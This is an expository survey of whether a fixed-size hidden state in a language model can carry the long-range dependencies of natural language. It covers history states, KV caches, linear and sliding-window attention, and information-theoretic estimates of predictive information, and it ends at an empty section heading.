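# Can a Fixed-Size Hidden State Capture the Long-Range Dependencies of Natural Language?

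## What carries the past of a text forward inside a language model?

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In a long text, it has to carry forward whatever in the earlier pages still bears on the next word. It does this with a hidden state, a set of numbers that it computes as it processes the text and keeps for later. In some designs the hidden state has a fixed size, however long the text. In others, including the transformer, which most current language models use, it grows with every token. Processing long texts takes much less computing when the size is fixed. Since the 1950s, researchers have asked in one form or another whether a fixed size can be enough for natural language, where a word may depend on something many pages back.

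Suppose a woman in a story drops a key into a piano on page two, and twelve pages later the text reads, "She needed the key, so she went straight to the piano." From the rest of that sentence alone, the last word could be almost anything that holds a key. To predict it well, a language model must still have, in some form, the fact that this key is in the piano, though it doesn't need the wording of page two. It has to store the fact before anything marks it as important, because on page two the key is one detail among dozens. *When Less Memory Helps* (Park and Yang, 2026) compares this with a driver who is asked, on arriving at work, how many of the cars on the road were red. The task would have been easy if the driver had been asked before the drive.

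*The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) presents about 10,000 passages from novels whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. For a passage to qualify, two people in a row had to guess the exact word after reading all of it, and then ten others had to fail after reading only the last sentence. About one candidate in 25 qualified. In one passage, the narrator begs not to have to wear a set of chains, and the last sentence ends with another character putting down the "chains". The passages average 75 tokens, so they show dependence across sentences but not across pages.

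Dependencies over longer distances are rarer. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models more and more of the preceding text until they predicted the next token correctly and with confidence. In texts of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75–80% of cases. However, the study counted only tokens that the models got right, so it leaves out words that the models got wrong because they missed a distant clue.

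### The history state

A language model can discard much of what it computes while reading. *L2M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas et al., 2025) calls the part that matters for memory the history state, which is the smallest set of intermediate values that, together with the current token, determines everything the model will predict from then on. If a version of the story with the key in the piano and a version with the key in the clock leave the same history state, the model will give the same probabilities for the rest of the book in both cases, whatever its other abilities.

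Reading then amounts to one operation, repeated:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, h_t is the history state after the model has read it, and f is a function fixed by training. The prediction for the next token is also a function of h_(t−1) and x_t, so tokens before position t can affect it only through h_(t−1). All the architectures below fit this form, but they differ in what h contains and whether it grows.

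In a classic recurrent network, h is a list of N numbers, the activations of its units. At each step, the network multiplies the old list by one matrix and the new token's vector by another, adds the products, and squashes the result into a fixed range. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it writes and erases, also keeps a second list, and both lists are part of the history state.

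State space models simplify the step. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) write the update in Mamba-2, a widely used state space model, as h_t = α_t h_(t−1) + γ_t B_t x_t. The vector B_t spreads the input over the entries of the state, γ_t scales it, and α_t, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state is kept. The layer computes all three from the current input, not from the state. As Park and Yang point out, a single such layer therefore cannot select what to store based on what it already holds. That takes at least two layers, with the lower one passing its stored content to the gates of the upper one. Mamba-3 adds a term for the previous input, x_(t−1), to the update, so by the definition above, its history state includes that input as well as h.

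A transformer with full attention instead computes three vectors for every token at each layer: a query, a key and a value. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values of all tokens up to i. The weight on token j is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j), where q_i is the query of token i and k_j is the key of token j, omitting a scaling constant. From earlier tokens, the model needs only their keys and values to process the next one. Running systems store these vectors in the KV cache, which Chen and colleagues identify as the transformer's history state. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) makes the same point in terms of systems theory, showing that continuing from the cache is mathematically identical to rereading the whole text.

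In applying the word "smallest" in the definition, Chen and colleagues count only the values that the network itself computes. The tokens alone would determine the model's behaviour just as well as the cache does, and they take far less space, but the model would then have to process the entire text again for every new word. Whether measured in tokens or in computed values, the memory of a full-attention transformer grows in proportion to the text.

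It has to grow because of the exponential. The weight on each old token depends on a query that does not exist yet, so the model cannot add up the values in advance. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced exp(q · k) with a product φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a simple function that turns a key or query into another vector of finite length. The query then moves outside the sum, and what remains inside is a matrix that the model can update by addition:

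S_t = S_(t−1) + φ(k_t) v_tᵀ

A second, smaller running sum normalises the weights. This method is called linear attention, and its history state has a fixed size. It does not work for the exact exponential, because the matching φ would need infinitely many entries. *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) describes S_t as the KV cache compressed into one matrix. Each step stores a value along the direction of its key, and multiplying by a query retrieves it. Many key-value pairs share the same matrix, so they interfere with one another as the text gets longer. Later versions decay old entries or overwrite stale ones.

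The remaining design keeps exact attention but limits its range. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) let each token attend only to the most recent W = 4,096 positions and overwrote the oldest keys and values with new ones. The cache therefore stops growing once the text is longer than the window, which makes a sliding-window transformer a fixed-state model. Information about a token can remain after its own keys and values are overwritten, since a key stored at position 5,000 may already reflect the token at position 1,000. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) put the furthest possible reach of L layers at L(W − 1) positions, because each layer can carry information across W − 1 positions. For the 32 layers of Mistral 7B, that is 131,040 positions. No information can carry beyond that distance, whereas a recurrent network has no such fixed cutoff.

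DeLise and Cromelin tested whether trained models use this relay. They placed a secret code in a text, cut the cache of five models to 512 positions, and asked for the code just after its own keys and values had dropped out of the cache. Mistral 7B picked the code from four options in 97% of trials and the small Qwen2.5 0.5B in 32%, where guessing gives 25%. With a longer introduction and the code ten positions past the edge of the window, Mistral 7B still reached 89%, but ten positions cover only the very start of the theoretical range.

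The table gives the number of values that one layer of each design stores after t tokens.

| Design | What the layer keeps | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | activations of its units | N |
| State space model (Mamba-2) | a short vector for each channel | expansion factor × width × entries per channel |
| Linear attention | one matrix per head | heads × key size × value size |
| Full attention | all keys and values | t × heads × (key size + value size) |
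| Sliding-window attention | the last W keys and values | the same, with t capped at W |

Some designs fall in between. *Key-Value Means* (2026) describes a compressed memory that its designers can keep at a fixed size or let grow, for instance with the square root of the text's length.

### State, width and parameters

The size of the history state is easy to confuse with the width of the model, which is the number of entries in the vector that represents a single position at each layer. The term "hidden state" adds to the confusion, because work on recurrent networks usually uses it for the memory, while transformer papers such as *Beyond Speedup* (2026) use it for the output of a layer at one token. Mistral 7B has a width of 4,096. For every token read, each of its 32 layers stores a key and a value of 128 entries each in eight heads. The history state therefore holds 65,536 numbers per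 token, sixteen times the width, and about 268 million once the window is full.

*A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026) calculates the size of Mamba-2's fixed state in each layer by multiplying the layer's width, its expansion factor and the number of entries per channel. A layer of width 1,024 with an expansion factor of 2 and 128 entries per channel stores 262,144 numbers. On short texts, such a state is often larger than the KV cache of a transformer with a similar number of parameters. Width also matters because the model computes the probabilities for the next word from a single vector of that length.

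The other size is the number of parameters, the weights that are set in training and don't change as the model reads. Mistral 7B has about seven billion. They hold what the model has learned about language and the world in general, such as that pianos have lids and that people who hide things tend to go back for them. The history state has to hold the fact that this key is in this piano. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) makes the same distinction for transformers, where the cache holds vectors derived from the context, separate from the learned weights. One copy of the weights can be used to process thousands of texts at once, with a separate state for each.

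Some evidence suggests that parameter count limits general knowledge in particular. Jiang and colleagues found that Mistral 7B matched Llama 2 models more than three times its size on tests of reasoning and comprehension, but only models 1.9 times its size on tests of factual knowledge. They attributed the difference to Mistral's small parameter count, but they inferred this from benchmark scores and did not measure what the weights store.

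The line between a model's weights and its history state blurs in two cases. First, the model may have been trained on the text it is reading, so its weights can supply the missing word. Paperno and colleagues used unpublished novels partly to keep outside knowledge from helping. Second, some models adjust some of their own weights as they read. Chen and colleagues count those weights as history state, as the definition requires, because they depend on the text and later predictions depend on them.

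### Entropy, mutual information and summaries

To compare what a state holds with what a text requires, both need a common unit. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied it: a device with two stable positions stores one bit, and N such devices store N bits. Shannon also treated written language as a random source that chooses each symbol with probabilities that depend on the symbols before it. Entropy measures how uncertain such a choice is. For a quantity Y that takes the value y with probability p(y),

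H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes the entropy of a language as the average number of binary digits needed per letter when the language is translated into 0s and 1s as efficiently as possible. Regularities, such as the tendency of H to follow T, lower the entropy.

The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. The mutual information is the difference,

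I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

and it is symmetric: X tells as much about Y as Y tells about X.

Suppose the woman in the story was equally likely to use any of four hiding places, and the author is equally likely to call each place by either of two names: piano or upright, clock or timepiece, stove or range, cupboard or dresser. Let X be the hiding place given on page two and Y the last word of the later sentence. Without page two, eight words are equally likely, so H(Y) = 3 bits. With page two, two equally likely words remain, so H(Y|X) = 1 bit. Page two therefore carries I(X;Y) = 2 bits about the last word. The remaining bit comes from the author's free choice of name, and no amount of memory can remove it.

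If a model keeps only a summary Z of page two, namely the room where the key lies, four equally likely words remain. Then H(Y|Z) = 2, and the summary carries only 1 bit about the last word. The best probability the model can give the right word falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

That loss is an instance of a general rule, the data processing inequality. If Z is computed from X alone, then

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Since X determines Z, knowing both tells no more about Y than knowing X alone. The chain rule then gives I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z), where the last term is the information about Y that X adds for someone who already has Z. In the example, this is 2 = 1 + 1. The last term cannot be negative, so a summary of the past cannot reveal more about the future than the full past does. Once an update has dropped a detail of page two, such as the key, no later processing of the state can restore it unless the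 text mentions the key again.

For a language model, X is the text so far, Z is the history state and Y is the text to come. Chen and colleagues use the inequality to relate the dependence between past and future in a model's output to the size of its history state. The inequality concerns how much information a state contains, not how easily a model can extract it. For example, a KV cache holds no more information than the tokens it was computed from, but it is far more useful for the next step of the computation.

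### From finite states to attention and back

People modeled text as the output of a process with limited memory before there were computers. In 1913, Andrey Markov sorted 20,000 successive letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants and counted the patterns of three, according to George Miller and Noam Chomsky's *Finitary Models* (1963). Shannon used the same approach in 1948 to generate mock English in which each letter depended on the one or two before it, or each word on the previous word. In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), Chomsky argued that no device with a finite number of states can generate all the sentences of English and nothing else. A sentence containing "either" and "or" can fit between an "if" and its "then", and a device that must complete m such nested pairs needs at least 2^m states. Chomsky granted that limiting sentence length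 would make a finite-state grammar possible, but thought it would be too complex to be useful.

The argument concerns which sentences are grammatical, not how well a device predicts, and 2^m states take only m bits to write down. Recurrent networks use this compact representation. In *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015), Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan point out that a Markov model needs a table over all its states, which becomes unmanageable as the context window grows. A layer of N two-valued units can represent 2^N states, while the computation it needs grows at most with the square of N. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever and colleagues used recurrent networks for translation: one network read the source sentence into a fixed-size vector, and another wrote the translation from it. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this vector was a bottleneck for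 long sentences, so they introduced attention, which let the second network look back at a separate vector for every source word. The transformer, introduced in 2017, kept attention and dropped recurrence. Its memory grows with the text, which has brought fixed-state models back. Lahoti and colleagues report that large hybrid models now combine ordinary attention with layers of Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet, a descendant of linear attention, and match pure transformers at much higher efficiency.

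## How much does the past of a text tell about its future?

In the story about the key, page two carried two bits about one later word. A hidden state has to handle more than that, because it must deal with all the information the text so far carries about the text still to come. To measure this information, researchers estimate how many bits a stretch of n tokens carries about the next n tokens. This quantity is the predictive information, I(n), which some papers call bipartite mutual information. It might level off after a page or two, or it might keep growing for as long as the text does. Researchers have tried to find out which happens by using human guessers, file compressors and, more recently, language models.

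### From uncertainty per token to predictive information

Let u_k be the conditional entropy of the k-th token of a stretch, given the k − 1 tokens before it. Assume also that the statistics of text don't depend on where a reader starts. By the chain rule, a stretch of n tokens has entropy H(n) = u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n. Two neighbouring stretches have entropy 2H(n) if one ignores the connection between them and H(2n) if one doesn't. The difference is the information they share:

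I(n) = 2H(n) − H(2n) = Σ (u_k − u_(n+k)), with k running from 1 to n

Each term of the sum compares two readers predicting the same token. One opened the book in the middle and has read k − 1 tokens, while the other started n tokens earlier. The term is the number of bits by which the second reader is less uncertain about that token.

So I(n) depends only on how fast uncertainty falls as the context gets longer. Suppose that it falls as a power law towards a floor:

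u_k = h + c k^(β−1), with β between 0 and 1

The letter h stands here for the entropy rate, not for the history state. The constant c is the extra uncertainty at the first token, in bits, and β is the growth exponent. Replacing the sum by an integral gives H(n) ≈ hn + (c/β) n^β. In 2H(n) − H(2n), the terms with h cancel, which leaves

I(n) ≈ (c/β)(2 − 2^β) n^β

The entropy rate h cancels out. An author's free choice between "piano" and "upright" raises h, but it does not add to the information the past carries about the future.

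For c = 4 bits and n = 2,048 tokens, β = 0.5 gives factors of 8, 0.586 and 45.3, so I(n) is about 212 bits. With β = 0.8, the factors are 5, 0.259 and 446, and I(n) is about 577 bits. The integral overshoots the exact sum by a few bits. When β = 0.5, most of the benefit comes early in the second stretch. Knowing the first stretch reduces uncertainty about the second stretch's first token by 3.9 bits, but about its last token by only 0.026 bits. When β = 0.8, the reduction for the last token is still 0.11 bits.

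If the extra uncertainty falls as c/k (the limit β = 0), the sum grows logarithmically, and every doubling of n adds the same 2.8 bits. If it falls faster, for instance as c/k², the sum converges and I(n) levels off. An extreme case is a text in which nothing beyond some fixed distance matters.

| Uncertainty above the entropy rate at token k, in bits | I(n) at 2,048 tokens | I(n) at 1,000,000 tokens |
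|---|---|---|
| 4/k² | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 4/k | 30 bits | 55 bits |
| 4/k^0.5 (β = 0.5) | 212 bits | 4,700 bits |
| 4/k^0.2 (β = 0.8) | 577 bits | 82,000 bits |

The two power laws differ by less than a factor of three at 2,048 tokens but by a factor of 17 at a million, so small errors in a measured exponent matter a great deal for long texts. A larger exponent can also mean less information at a given length. With β = 0.95 and the same c, the formula gives 401 bits at 2,048 tokens, fewer than with β = 0.8, because the uncertainty falls so slowly that it has barely dropped by then.

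### Guessers and file compressors

In 1951, Shannon estimated the entropy of English by showing people the first N letters of a passage and having them guess the next letter until they got it right. A perfect copy of the person guessing could recover the passage from the number of guesses each letter took, so these numbers contain the same information as the text. Their statistics give upper and lower bounds on the conditional entropy of the next letter. With 100 letters of context, the bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter.

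Shannon thought that uncertainty levelled off at about that point, as Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) recount in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fit a decay proportional to 1/√N that never levels off, which in the notation above means β = 0.5 and an entropy rate of zero. His evidence was thin, with about a dozen data points, none beyond 100 characters, on what Dębowski (2011), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, calls a "straightish line". According to *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law*, later researchers with better estimators also fitted an exponent of about 1/2 for texts, and about 1/4 for transcripts of classical music.

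Hilberg originally claimed that the entropy of a text grows only as the square root of its length. The average new information per letter would then shrink towards zero, and a long enough book would become almost perfectly predictable. *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) formulates the version in use today, in which the mutual information between two adjacent blocks of text grows as a power of their length. This version allows any entropy rate, because the rate cancels out of the mutual information. Hilberg's original claim implies this version, but the reverse doesn't hold.

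People can't keep track of thousands of pages while guessing letters, so researchers turned to file compressors for longer texts. They compress each half of a book separately, then the whole book at once. The number of bits saved by compressing the whole book at once is an estimate of the information the halves share. In 2015, Dębowski used this method to obtain an exponent of about 0.95 for texts of up to millions of tokens.

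There are two reasons to think this is too high. The first is that compressors are imperfect, and their inefficiency can itself look like a power law. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) shows this for the Lempel-Ziv code, a standard compression method that replaces repeated strings with references to earlier ones. With this code, the estimated information grows roughly as a power law even for a source with a fixed number of unknown parameters, where the true growth is only logarithmic. A more refined code, the switch distribution, gave a power law for natural language and logarithmic growth for the simple source. This supports the conjecture but casts doubt on any exponent estimated with the cruder code.

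The second reason, as Scheibner and colleagues point out, is that a compressor starts out knowing no English and learns it from the file it is compressing. The first half of the book therefore helps with the second half partly by supplying common words and spellings, which a language model already has in its weights. A history state only needs to hold what the first half adds for a reader who already knows the language.

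Estimators from machine learning have also had problems. Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Sirui Lu and others that found an exponent of 0.82 for passages of up to 200 tokens. The study estimated that 50 tokens carried more information about the next 50 than about the next 150, which is impossible because the 150 include the 50.

### Language models as measuring instruments

A trained language model has learned English and assigns a probability to any continuation of any text, so it can stand in for the true distribution of language, which nobody knows. Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B, a transformer with 405 billion parameters, in this way on English Wikipedia and on PG19, a collection of books published before 1919.

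Call the first part of a passage X and the second part Y, and let q be the model's probability. Their direct estimator is the average, over real passages, of

log q(Y | X) − log q(Y)

that is, the log-probability of the second part when the model has read the first, minus its log-probability when the model starts cold. The other estimator, vCLUB, replaces the cold start with a wrong start. It subtracts log q(Y | X′), where X′ is the first part of some unrelated passage. If q were exactly the true distribution, the direct estimator would equal the mutual information and vCLUB would be an upper bound on it.

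Both estimates rose as a power of length over thousands of tokens. Fits for passages split into two unequal parts gave exponents from about 0.6 to 0.83, with the direct estimator toward the higher end. Equal splits gave consistent results. At a total length of 4,096 tokens, the direct fits give roughly 1,800 to 2,400 bits, several times the amount in the worked example with c = 4 and β = 0.8.

In the abstract of the conference version, Chen and colleagues say that they "rigorously verify" the scaling law in natural language. "Rigorously" is too strong for curves fitted to a model's output, and their own appendix lists several biases. One arises because Llama was trained to predict text that follows a start-of-document marker. The second part of a passage usually begins in mid-sentence, so the model assigns its first few tokens too little probability, which makes the estimate of shared information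 too high. To reduce this error, Chen and colleagues mixed the model's estimate for the first two tokens with counts of token pairs in the corpus, at weights of one fifth and four fifths. The weights look arbitrary, but they matter little for long passages, where the estimates with and without the correction converge.

For long passages, the estimates are too low instead. To predict Y from X as well as possible, the model must have learned every dependency between them, which is harder than predicting Y alone, and whatever it misses lowers the estimate. Since the estimates are too high for short passages and too low for long ones, the fitted exponent should be too small, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the true β is probably higher than their fits. Results from two other models fit this explanation. Llama 3.1 70B, which is smaller, and DeepSeek V3 Base both gave lower estimates at long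 lengths than the 405B model did. For DeepSeek, Chen and colleagues suspect its training on unrelated documents joined end to end, as well as its mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token to specialised parts of the network and may depend on first identifying the topic. However, if better models give higher estimates, nobody knows how far the 405B model's own estimates fall short.

Memorization is another possible source of error, and it would raise the estimates. Old books and Wikipedia articles are widely available online, so Llama may have been trained on many of them. If a model has memorized a book, the opening pages will appear to contain an enormous amount of information about the rest.

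Scheibner and colleagues measured uncertainty as a function of context, using the average code length, where the code length is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the next token. This average is an upper bound on the conditional entropy u_k, and exceeds it by however much the model falls short of the best possible predictor. They tested four transformers: OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they trained themselves. The nine collections of text they used included C4, a large filtered sample of web pages, and dated BBC news articles, chosen so that models could be tested on text published after their training.

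For all four models, the code length of web text was still falling at about 10,000 characters (some 2,100 tokens). Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four curves agree almost perfectly. Below 100 characters they differ, apparently because the models do well on long texts while missing some regularities of spelling and grammar. The agreement at long range is the best sign that the curves reflect the text more than the peculiarities of one model, although all four models are transformers trained on similar material.

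As the context grew, uncertainty fell unevenly across tokens. More and more tokens became almost certain, while the uncertainty of the rest fell slowly, and the two changes contributed about equally to the drop in the average. This agrees with the finding by Vakilian and colleagues that the last 96 tokens are enough for most correct predictions. Distant context helps a great deal with a few tokens, such as the hiding place of the key, and very little with most others.

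Code lengths for poetry were well above those for web text and Wikipedia, and they approached a plateau, so predictive information in poems may stop growing. However, the poetry strings were only 2,048 tokens long, half the length of the others. Scheibner and colleagues also leave open whether the differences between genres come from the texts or from how much of each genre was in the models' training data.

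If only the last R characters directly affected the next one, the conditional entropy could not keep falling beyond R characters of context. Scheibner and colleagues infer that direct dependencies in web text extend to nearly 10,000 characters. They also allow for another explanation: the whole document may share a hidden variable, such as its topic, that a reader can infer more precisely as the context grows. In either case, earlier text keeps adding information about what comes next.

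### A distant word and a whole passage

Much of the older evidence for long-range dependence concerns two-point mutual information, the information that one token or character carries about another at distance d. This measure is popular because it can be estimated without a language model, by counting how often each pair of characters occurs at distance d and comparing this with how often the pair would occur by chance.

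Scheibner and colleagues did this with about a billion character pairs and an alphabet of 93 characters. In web text, most of the two-point information disappeared within 5 to 10 characters, but a small remainder extended over thousands. This remainder decayed extremely slowly, as d^(−0.12), over at least a hundredfold range of distances. In Wikipedia, it was smaller and seemed to drop more abruptly after about 1,000 characters. Values this small are easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues, who counted pairs of tokens, found that sampling error alone produces a false plateau at large distances. After they fitted and subtracted a constant, the plateau became a power-law decay.

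A slow decay in two-point information is not evidence that a model needs a long memory. Chen and colleagues describe a source that draws one token at random from a vocabulary of M tokens and then repeats it forever. Each token determines all the others, so the two-point information is log₂ M bits at every distance. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is 16.6 bits, far more than any pair of distant words in English shares. Yet the predictive information is also log₂ M bits for every n, and a reader who remembers one token can predict all the rest.

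The opposite error is also possible. If one row lists n fair coin flips and a second row records whether each pair of neighbouring flips matched, no single flip gives any information about any single entry in the second row, so every two-point value between the rows is zero. But the whole first row determines the second, and the two rows share n − 1 bits.

Chen and colleagues showed the same thing with more language-like dependence by constructing two families of artificial sequences from Gaussian random numbers. The two-point information between the most distant elements decays as the same power law in both families, so measuring this decay cannot distinguish them. However, the block-to-block information grows as a power of length in one family and only as a logarithm in the other.

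The same objection applies to an analogy between language and matter at a phase transition, where correlations between two points also decay as a power of distance. Chen and colleagues point out that the information between neighbouring blocks grows only logarithmically in such one-dimensional systems, so a similar two-point curve is no reason to expect similar growth. Two-point information does provide a lower bound on the information between blocks. If one character carries 0.001 bits about another across the middle of a passage, then the first half carries at least 0.001 bits about the second.

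### A power law, a logarithm or a ceiling?

The falling code lengths that Scheibner and colleagues found are compatible with very different growth exponents, because the exponent depends on the value at which the curve eventually levels off. In *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, De Giuli (2026) read the data points off their published curves and fitted them with a slow decay to a positive floor. The formula comes from a theory of random grammars and behaves like a power law for long contexts, with an exponent that plays the role of β. The fitted β was 0.21 to 0.36 for web text, depending on the model, 0.33 for poetry, and 0.09 for Wikipedia. The floors were between 0.69 and 1.20 bits per character, highest for poetry. At β = 0.09, doubling the length of a text adds 6% to its predictive information, and such slow growth is hard to distinguish from logarithmic growth.

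In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues found much higher values. They trained models from scratch on more and more data until the loss at short context lengths stopped changing, and took the result as the conditional entropy of the text. It fell as n^(−0.325) in TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and as n^(−0.265) in WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Since uncertainty falls as n^(β−1), these correspond to β ≈ 0.68 and 0.74. Transformers of different designs, a state space model and a method based on counting strings all gave the same curve. For comparison, the researchers cite a 2016 compression study, mostly of news text, with an exponent of 0.23, or β = 0.77.

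Much of the gap may arise because Cagnetta and colleagues fitted a power law to the loss itself, without first subtracting an entropy rate. Suppose that the true uncertainty at the kth token is 3 + 4/√k bits, so that the entropy rate is 3 bits and β = 0.5. The uncertainty is then 5 bits at the 4th token and 3.5 bits at the 64th. A pure power law through these two points falls as k^(−0.13), which would give β = 0.87. If the entropy rate is well above zero, exponents from such fits are too high.

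De Giuli's values may be too low for the opposite reason. For Llama and Qwen, the measured code lengths keep falling over the last fivefold increase in context, where the fitted curves have nearly flattened, so the fitted entropy rates are probably too high. De Giuli also collected the points by clicking on a digitised plot, with an error of about 0.02 bits per character at long range, and adjusted some fits by hand. Chen and colleagues' method doesn't require an estimate of the entropy rate, which cancels in the subtraction, but it has the biases described above.

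A further difficulty is that a model's code length can fall with more context even when the text contains no dependence. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B sequences of tokens drawn uniformly at random. The models' perplexity, the number of equally likely choices that would give the same code length, still fell as the context grew, roughly as a power law and about as steeply as on real text. The models were probably inferring the type of sequence from the context. Some of the fall in code length on ordinary prose may have the same cause.

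Barenholtz addressed this by showing the model up to 1,024 tokens of context before a 30-token target in the middle of a document, first in their real order and then in random order, and counting only the extra benefit of the real order. On random sequences, the difference was close to zero. On ten collections of writing and speech from six language families, the extra benefit per token of context fell approximately as 1/d, where d is the distance from the target. The exponent was 1.04 measured in perplexity and 1.18 measured in log-probability. The second figure gives the growth exponent β. If uncertainty falls as n^(β−1), the gain from one more token of context falls as n^(β−2), so 1.18 corresponds to β = 0.82.

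The 0.82 figure covers only the benefit that depends on word order. It is not an estimate of the total benefit, because the scrambled copy still contains the text's vocabulary and topic, which also help prediction. It does suggest that the slow improvement on real text comes from more than the model adapting to that vocabulary and topic. Useful information was also spread widely through the earlier text. When Barenholtz deleted one earlier sentence at a time, about 90% of the nearest sentences helped the prediction, as did 55–60% of those more than 500 tokens back.

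| Measurement | Text | Longest context | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilberg, from Shannon's guessing game | English prose | 100 characters | 0.5 |
| Dębowski, compression | long texts | millions of tokens | 0.95 |
| Chen and colleagues, mutual information | books, Wikipedia | thousands of tokens | 0.6–0.83 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, loss without a floor | simple stories, Wikipedia | tens of tokens | 0.68, 0.74 |
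| Barenholtz, word order only | ten collections | 1,024 tokens | 0.82 |
| De Giuli, code length with a floor | web text, Wikipedia, poetry | thousands of tokens | 0.09–0.36 |

The evidence suggests that predictive information in books and web text grows faster than logarithmically up to a few thousand tokens. Between 100 and 4,000 tokens, logarithmic growth would less than double it, while growth as a power of 0.6 would multiply it by nine. Moderate biases would not hide a difference that large, and even the weaker models that Chen and colleagues tried gave curves closer to a power law than to a logarithm. The evidence is weaker for Wikipedia, where the refitted exponent is tiny, and weakest for poetry, where predictive information may already be nearing a ceiling. None of these fits can rule out a ceiling at longer lengths.

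If a measurement does show a ceiling, the cause may be the model rather than the language. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, a model can learn to use words at a given distance only if their correlation with the next word stands out from the noise in its training data. The noise shrinks as the square root of the amount of data, and in their two collections the correlation at distance n shrinks a little more slowly than 1/n, so a model needs three to four times as much data to use words twice as far back. In their experiments, the usable distance was only a few tens of tokens. When Scheibner and colleagues followed their own model through training, the code length at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while at long contexts it improved much more slowly. A curve that flattens at 10,000 characters could therefore mean that earlier text holds no further information about what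 comes next, or that the model needed more training.

The compression estimate, which has the blank-slate problem, is the only exponent in the table measured directly on texts longer than a few thousand tokens. The others have to be extrapolated to longer texts. From 2,000 tokens to a million, predictive information less than doubles if the exponent is 0.09 and grows about 170-fold if it is 0.83.

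## What kind of source makes this information keep growing?

Measurements on real text leave open whether predictive information would grow forever, but researchers can calculate the answer for an artificial source because they know its rules. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby simulated three rows of a billion spins, values that point either up or down. In the first row, each spin tended to line up with its neighbour, with a strength that never changed. In the second, they redrew that strength at random every 400,000 spins. In the third, spins also influenced distant spins, through many couplings that weakened with distance and that they redrew just as often.

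In all three rows, the entropy of a string of spins had a part proportional to the string's length. That part cancels out of I(n), so the researchers subtracted it. The remainder was constant for the fixed strength, grew as a logarithm of the length for the redrawn strength, and grew as a power of the length for the many couplings. With a fixed strength, only the last spin helps to predict the next one. A redrawn strength is one unknown number, which a reader can estimate more precisely from a longer string. With many couplings, a longer string always reveals weaker couplings that could not be detected in a shorter one.

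### A finite number of states

A hidden Markov model is a source that moves at random among unseen states and emits a symbol from each. If it has m states, its past and future share at most log₂ m bits. To prove this, cut the text at any point and let S be the state of the source at the cut. The source has no other memory, so the future depends on the past only through S. The past and S together tell at least as much about the future as the past alone, and exactly as much as S alone. Therefore

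I(past; future) ≤ I(S; future) ≤ H(S) ≤ log₂ m

The last step holds because entropy is largest when all m states are equally likely.

The bound holds however slowly the source's dependence on its past fades, because the proof doesn't involve time. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a source that repeats one fixed string of binary symbols forever. If the string has 1,024 symbols and the starting point is random, the current position determines the position a million symbols later, yet the past and future share at most 10 bits of information.

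The lowest of the fits by Chen and colleagues, about 1,800 bits for a passage of 4,096 tokens, would require a hidden Markov model with at least 2^1800 states. The shared information of any finite-state source has a ceiling, so if the growth never stops, no finite number of states is enough. Dębowski used this argument against "monkey-typing", the idea that typing letters and spaces at random would produce the same distribution of word frequencies as human writing.

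### A finite number of unknown parameters

Suppose someone picks a coin with a bias chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 and flips it repeatedly. The flips are independent given the bias, but a reader who doesn't know the bias can learn about it from past flips, where only the number of heads matters. As *Hilberg Exponents* shows, the number of heads in n flips is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n, so two stretches of n flips share at most log₂(n + 1) bits.

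The actual growth is about half as fast. After n flips, the share of heads typically differs from the true bias by about 1/√n, so a reader can distinguish roughly √n values of the bias. Identifying one of them takes ½ log₂ n bits. Bialek and colleagues derive the general result for k unknown parameters. A reader who doesn't know the parameters must average the probability of the data over all possible parameter values. Only values within about 1/√n of the true ones in each of the k directions still fit the data well, and these make up about n^(−k/2) of the whole range. The reader therefore needs about (k/2) log₂ n more bits to encode the data than someone who knows the parameters. Two neighbouring stretches share this number of bits, up to a constant.

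With 400 unknown parameters, this comes to about 2,200 bits at n = 2,048, close to what Chen and colleagues measured. But doubling the length would add only 200 bits, whereas a power law with β = 0.6 would add more than 1,100. A source with finitely many parameters can match a power law at one length but not at all lengths. Bialek and colleagues trace power-law growth to sources with infinitely many parameters, such as an unknown smooth curve, whose finer details become visible with more data.

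### An endless stock of facts

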